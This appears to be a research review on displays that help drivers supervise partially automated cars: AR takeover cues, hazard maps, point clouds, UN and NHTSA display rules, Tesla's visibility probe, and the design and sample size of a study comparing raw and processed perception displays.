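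Participants with AR took over significantly faster and had fewer crashes. They looked less at the instrument cluster, and their workload ratings did not differ from the other group's. These results are better evidence for windshield marks than the passenger studies are, because these participants were supervising the automation.

But many participants crashed with either display, and the researchers concluded that partially automated cars need a technical fallback in cities. Participants with AR also trusted the system more, although it malfunctioned in both groups. If that trust made drivers watch less carefully on later trips, they could lose some of the time the AR display had saved. Two malfunctions in one drive cannot show whether this happens, and participants may have been on guard for the second after experiencing the first.

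A display can also make people feel prepared without telling them much. In an online study, Colley and colleagues showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks. Eight groups saw a takeover request with different amounts of information, and four of these groups also heard spoken messages. A ninth group received no warning or other information, to represent a silent failure.

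People who saw the most detailed display without speech rated their situation awareness at 22.5, compared with 16.0 in the group with no warning. But both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers to four questions about details of the scene, such as the speed limit and the colour of the car ahead. Only 16% of all participants knew how many people were at the roadworks.

Nobody in this study had to take control, and all participants were told to watch attentively, which probably helped the group without a warning. The result therefore does not show that warnings are useless. Self-rated awareness was again a poor measure of what participants had noticed.

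### Hazards outside the driver's view

A car can receive data from roadside sensors or other vehicles about a hazard its driver cannot yet see, such as an accident beyond a hill. Wiegand (2020), in *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two ways to display such hazards.

In the first experiment, 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle on a motorway. On one drive, the car requested a takeover 10 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. On the other, a small 3D model of the motorway appeared above the gearshift 10 seconds before the request. Participants could scroll along it to find the obstacle.

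With the model, drivers positioned the car better and drove more slowly, and their average effort rating fell from 11 to 5.6 on a 20-point scale. But they also had 10 more seconds to prepare, twice as long as without the model (an extra 300 metres at 30 metres per second), and the car stopped their video as soon as the model appeared. A simple message at the same moment might have worked just as well. Wiegand acknowledges that the model draws the driver's eyes away from the road and is useful only when there is plenty of time.

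The lower average speed with the model, 3.8 metres per second compared with 8.6 without it, is not clearly an improvement either. Wiegand interprets it as earlier and more appropriate slowing, but 3.8 metres per second is only 14 km/h, and other drivers could run into a car moving that slowly on a motorway.

The second experiment came closer to supervision. Twenty-four people in a simulator had to brake when their car was heading for an accident, for example when it was about to overtake while a fast vehicle approached from behind. A small map on the windshield showed the nearest traffic and coloured the vehicles involved red. On some drives, participants also saw arrows pointing to more distant vehicles, wedges indicating their positions, or a simple warning symbol.

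Wiegand paused each scene just before the collision and asked participants what they had seen and what would happen next. They predicted events best with the wedges, scoring 1.83 out of 2 on average, compared with 1.71 with the symbol and 1.52 with the map alone. But the wedges produced the highest workload, at 31.4 out of 100, compared with 23.6 for the symbol. Overall performance was best with the symbol.

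The display that best helps the driver understand a hazard is therefore not always the best one for an emergency. When the driver has only seconds to react, a familiar warning symbol may be enough to get them to brake. The wedges might be more useful a minute earlier, when the driver has time to work out where the danger is.

### How well drivers take over

In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, the arrow prompted quick, strong braking. The median braking time was 3.04 seconds with the arrow and 3.56 seconds with the vibration alone. Such braking could prevent a crash with the vehicle ahead, but it also gives a driver following closely less time to react. The word "BRAKE" in the outdoor experiment described earlier had a similar drawback.

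Drivers can also steer into danger when the display is correct. With the red barrier in view, participants still failed to brake and wait in about 15% of the events that required it, either because they did not notice the barrier in time or because they did not act on it. Some pulled out in front of the faster cars, which then had to brake.

The display that gives the fastest reactions may not give the smoothest takeover. In the four-way comparison by Stojmenova Pečečnik and Sodnik, participants accelerated more gently and strayed less from their path with the ordinary head-up displays, but braked more gently with AR. These measures cover whole trips, half of which participants drove manually, so they only roughly indicate how smooth the takeovers were.

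*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* found no difference in takeover quality between the two displays among participants who avoided a crash, but this comparison can hide an improvement because it leaves out the drivers who crashed. Suppose 10 out of 20 drivers avoid a crash without AR and 15 out of 20 with it. The five additional drivers would have crashed without AR, so they are probably slower or less skilful than the other ten. Their late, rough manoeuvres lower the AR group's average, even though AR helped them avoid a crash.

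### Wrong and missing marks

Eriksson and colleagues used marks that were always correct, so their results show the most that such marks can do. They note that unreliable support can cause errors of omission, where the driver fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where the driver follows a wrong suggestion without checking it.

Eriksson and colleagues' head-tracking data give some reason to worry about the second error. In the braking events, shortly after the request, participants with the arrow kept their heads pointed more towards the road ahead than those with only the vibration. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the arrow reduced the need to check the left lane, or that participants were looking at the arrow itself. If a faulty system displayed a green arrow towards an occupied lane, a driver who had stopped checking could steer into another car.

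Missing marks are a particular problem in silent failures, because a single detection error can remove both the mark and the car's response. On takeover requests, Colley and colleagues make the related point that a system with all the information about a situation could possibly handle it itself. But a mark can still help when the car detects an obstacle correctly and then steers or brakes badly.

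The balance between these cases affects whether the 21-metre saving survives. Suppose the car has detected the hazard in 40% of silent failures, and a mark saves 21 metres. In the other 60% there is no mark, and a driver who has come to rely on marks reacts half a second late, which costs 15 metres. The average effect is

0.4 × 21 − 0.6 × 15 = −0.6 metres

so drivers would on average be slightly worse off with the display. If reliance delayed them by only 0.2 seconds, the average would be a gain of 4.8 metres. These figures are assumptions too, and none of the takeover experiments described here measured how much drivers slow down when an expected mark is missing.

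None of these studies showed drivers a point cloud, range image or object list either. The online study by Colley and colleagues comes closest, since its category for the most specific information includes visualised raw data. Only three of the 32 published designs they reviewed fell into that category, and the version they tested used AR to highlight objects such as traffic signs.

A point cloud could reveal an obstacle that the detector missed, but a driver who looks down for one second and needs another to interpret the points travels 60 metres in that time at motorway speed.

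## Display rules and how to test two displays against each other

US distraction guidelines limit most glances away from the road to two seconds, so a two-second look at a point cloud is just within the limit. The UN regulation for Level 2 systems does not require a car to react until the driver has looked away for five seconds. Neither document's display rules specify how to draw a detected pedestrian.

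### UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving driver control assistance systems, which correspond to SAE Level 2. The system must tell the driver whether it is active, which manoeuvre is under way or planned, and what the driver needs to do. It must also report faults and any operating limits it detects that it has reached or is approaching.

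Detected road users are not on this list, so a car could provide everything on it without showing any pedestrians. The car must, however, continuously display the speed limit it has determined. All messages must be unambiguous and timely, which arguably rules out a badly flickering display, but the regulation sets no maximum rate of wrong or missing marks. Its introduction suggests that a separate standard could make displays and signals uniform across manufacturers.

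The rules on operating limits are relevant to fog and glare. The system must "aim to" detect when it has exceeded a limit and then notify the driver immediately. The regulation uses "aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If a system cannot detect one of its limits, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The driver therefore gets no warning when the system fails to detect that its sensors have a poor view.

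The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes. The dashboard and instrument panel do not count as areas relevant to driving, so a driver studying a point cloud there counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car has at most five seconds before it must tell the driver to look at the road. It must intensify the warning within another three seconds and, within five more, order the driver to take over. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 30 metres per second, it can cover 150 metres before the first warning and 540 metres before it must begin the stop.

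A driver absorbed in windshield AR marks would probably get none of these warnings. According to the regulation's own introduction, monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task. The European Transport Safety Council makes the same point in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), and argues that a driver who is looking ahead may still not be ready to intervene.

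This matters more as the regulation allows cars to do more. According to ETSC, the second series of amendments, which a UN committee adopted in June 2026, lets a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes minutes of an earlier meeting at which China's representative asked for evidence that the previous versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems.

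The June 2026 text reportedly limits elaborate visualizations. This would restrict what a manufacturer can show, but it would not establish whether a pedestrian is better shown as a box or as a cluster of points.

### NHTSA's glance criteria

The two-second criterion comes from NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, which the agency issued in 2013 as voluntary guidance. In the simulator version of the test, 24 people follow a car at 50 mph (80 km/h) while using a device. NHTSA recommends making the task unavailable while driving unless at least 21 of the 24 meet each of these criteria:

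- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds.
- Their glances away from the road average 2 seconds or less.
- Their glances add up to 12 seconds or less for the whole task.

At the test speed, the car travels about 45 metres in two seconds.

These criteria suit a task with a beginning and an end, such as entering an address, but a driver can keep checking a perception display for the whole trip. Someone who looks at it for one second in every 20 reaches the 12-second total after four minutes, without any long glances. Participants also drive manually during the test, so it does not show how long they would look at the display if the car were steering.

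It is unclear whether the guidelines cover perception displays. They apply to entertainment, messages and some driving-related tasks, including route navigation and operating cruise control, but not to safety warnings or displays with information necessary for safe operation. A manufacturer could argue that a perception display is exempt from the glance limits because supervising drivers need to see what the car has detected.

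The guidelines are much stricter if the display is only a convenience. They recommend blocking video while driving, with exceptions for uses such as reversing cameras and navigation maps, and advise against photorealistic or three-dimensional map detail. An annotated camera view or Tesla's Reality View would be hard to reconcile with this advice. A moving point cloud might be too, since the guidelines define video as full-motion visual information. Whether a display counts as a convenience matters more than the two-second figure, but the guidelines do not mention perception displays, and manufacturers may ignore the advice.

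### Euro NCAP and China

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, also grades assisted-driving systems. A poor grade may hurt sales, but it does not keep a car off the road.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China was developing a national Level 2 standard corresponding to Regulation 171. China published a separate mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in July 2026. It takes effect in July 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems (Digital Trends, 2026), so it does not apply to a car that the driver has to supervise. Euro NCAP's tests or China's Level 2 standard could include rules for drawing detected objects, so the gap in the UN and US texts may not be worldwide.

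### NHTSA's analysis of Tesla's visibility warnings

US regulators can also act after crashes. On 19 March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the agency must complete this step before seeking a recall. In October 2024, it had begun a preliminary evaluation covering 2.4 million vehicles.

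NHTSA linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect glare, dust or similar conditions, or gave no alert until just before impact. The system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's concern that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine incidents.

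On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, says that the inquiry covers a 2024 change to Tesla's visibility alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its sound. If that account is right, a driver supervising the system has to be looking at the screen to notice the alert.

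The analysis had apparently neither led to a recall nor been closed by October 2026, since the timeline of regulatory events that Digital Trends published that month lists neither. The investigation concerns whether the car warns the driver about poor visibility, not how Tesla draws other vehicles, so its outcome may leave that question open.

### Making the two displays comparable

No rule settles the choice between raw and processed displays, and no published experiment has compared them, so researchers would have to run the comparison themselves. A simulator is the safest place for it, because the test requires the car to fail without warning.

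The raw display could be a point cloud with identical plain boxes around every detected object. The processed display could be a camera image with boxes in the same places, coloured by risk. Both should use the same detections, smoothing against flicker, delay and screen. Otherwise, a processed display on the windshield might do better than a point cloud on the centre screen only because drivers do not have to look down.

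Even then, the displays differ in two ways, because only one has a camera picture and only one has risk colours. If the processed display performs better, either difference could be the reason. A third version, with plain boxes on the camera picture, would separate the two effects but would require another group of participants. It makes sense to add it only if the first comparison shows a difference worth explaining.

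A comparison of two displays also needs a group with no perception display. Suppose drivers miss 20% of hazards with the point cloud, 15% with the processed display and 10% with neither. Researchers who tested only the two displays would recommend the processed one, although drivers miss fewer hazards with no display.

Participants must know that they are responsible for intervening, and must be able to brake and steer. They should resemble the driving public more closely than students do. The sample in NHTSA's guidelines is a reasonable model. It has equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from four age groups, the youngest 18 to 24 and the oldest 55 or over.

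### Untrained and trained drivers

Untrained drivers should get only the short introduction a car buyer might receive. A second group should practise with their display until they reach a set standard, such as finding 90% of the pedestrians in unfamiliar scenes. A standard is better than a fixed number of hours because nobody knows how long people need to learn to read a point cloud.

Drivers with the processed display must be trained to the same standard as those with the raw display. If only the raw-display group practised, any improvement could come from extra time in the simulator. For the same reason, the trained drivers without a display should practise supervising for a similar time.

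NHTSA's alternative distraction test is a convenient way to check the training. Participants wear goggles that alternately let them see the device for 1.5 seconds and block their view for 1.5 seconds until they finish the task. Researchers could use the same goggles to measure how many brief looks drivers need to spot a pedestrian the detector has missed. If most drivers still can't find the pedestrian in the point cloud after training, there is little reason to pay for hundreds of long simulator drives.

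### Correct, missed and false marks

If every mark were correct, drivers would soon learn to rely on the display, and the study would only measure how well a perfect detector helps them. The drive should therefore include errors at a realistic rate, with the same errors on both displays:

| Mark on the display | What the car does | What the driver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark on a pedestrian who steps out | Brakes in time | Keep watching |
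| Correct mark on a pedestrian who steps out | Does not brake | Brake |
| No mark on a pedestrian who steps out | Does not brake | Brake |
| No mark on a pedestrian who stays on the pavement | Continues safely | Keep watching |
| False mark where nobody is standing | Continues safely | Keep watching |

The second and third rows are silent failures, and the study needs both. Either display can reveal a pedestrian who has no box because the detector missed her, but only the processed display has a risk colour to help the driver when the detector finds her and the car does not brake. A study with only one type of failure could favour one of the displays by design.

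Each driver should face only one silent failure, because anyone who has just had to brake for a pedestrian will watch the next pedestrian more closely. The failure should come near the end of a drive of about an hour, at a time that varies between drivers. An hour is long enough for the early decline in vigilance and perhaps for fatigue.

Testing whether the display itself tires drivers would require another group of participants who face the failure in the first ten minutes. Fatigue also concerns regulators. In a letter to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected that one of the company's features might encourage drowsy drivers to switch on Full Self-Driving.

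### The primary outcome

The primary outcome should be the share of drivers who, in a silent failure, do not brake or steer in time to avoid a collision. Unlike an average takeover time, this measure includes drivers who never react. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared must start braking no later than about 7 metres, or 0.7 seconds, before it reaches the pedestrian.

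A driver could score perfectly by braking for every pedestrian, so researchers should also count needless interventions and decide beforehand how many are acceptable. If a display reduces missed hazards from 20% to 10% but makes drivers brake hard for ten harmless pedestrians an hour, the rear-end collisions it causes may outnumber the collisions it prevents.

Self-rated workload is unsuitable as the primary outcome because a lower score can be good or bad. Drivers might rate their workload at 40 out of 100 with one display and miss 10% of hazards, but rate it at 25 with another and miss 20%. The second display would score better on workload because its users had stopped checking the road properly. The group without a display might well report the lowest workload, since they have nothing extra to read. Ratings are still worth collecting because they may help explain why drivers miss hazards.

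### How many drivers the study needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For an average, such as the time drivers spend looking at the screen, the approximate number of people is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d² if each person uses both displays

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² in each group if each person uses one

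where d is the difference in standard deviations. A medium effect, d = 0.5, gives 31 and 63. Small-sample corrections raise these to about 34 people and 64 per group.

The smaller number depends on how strongly people's results on the two displays correlate, because d in the first formula uses the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two results. If the displays differ by half the standard deviation of people's results on one display, the study needs 34 people at a correlation of 0.5 and about 46 at 0.3.

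Having everyone use both displays works for glances or reading speed. It does not work well for silent failures, because the first one changes how people behave during the second. The primary outcome therefore needs separate groups, and because it is a percentage, it also needs a different formula:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hazards missed with the two displays, and p is their average. To tell a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, each group needs about 199 people.

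| Study | People needed |
|---|---|
| Medium difference in an average, everyone uses both displays | 34 |
| Medium difference in an average, separate groups | 128 |
| 10% or 20% missed hazards, two displays | 398 |
| The same, plus a group without a display | 597 |
| All three conditions, with trained and untrained drivers | 1,194 |

The last three rows assume that everyone completes the drive. If 10% drop out, for example because of simulator sickness, each group must start with about 222 people. The same ten-point difference is also harder to detect when misses are common. Telling a 40% miss rate from a 50% one takes about 388 people per group. Miss rates that high are a real possibility, since many participants crashed with either display in the AR experiment on silent failures.

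Published studies are far smaller. Gao and colleagues tested 20 supervising drivers, Eriksson and colleagues tested 25 people in their takeover experiment, and the AR experiment had 52 participants. If those 52 had been split evenly into two groups, the study would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting a difference between missing 10% of hazards and missing 20%. It could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as 10% against 44%. The online studies by Colley and colleagues had more than 200 participants, but these were divided into eight or nine groups, and nobody had to intervene.

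NHTSA's sample of 24 drivers is not a guide to how many are needed to compare two displays either, because it is meant for deciding whether one task passes a fixed limit. It is fairly lenient even for that purpose, since a task still has about a 26% chance of meeting a criterion that one driver in five fails.

A study would need fewer participants if each driver faced several silent failures. With four failures per driver and a correlation of 0.2 between one driver's results, about 80 people per group would be enough instead of 199. But drivers would stay alert in a car that nearly hit four pedestrians in an hour, so the study would no longer measure how people supervise a car that almost always drives well.

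A better way to save money is to start with the goggles test on 34 people, then run the long drives with untrained drivers only. The second stage would still need 597 people for the three conditions. With an hour of driving each, plus half an hour for instructions and practice, it would take about 900 hours of simulator time, which is a lot for one laboratory but feasible for several working together.
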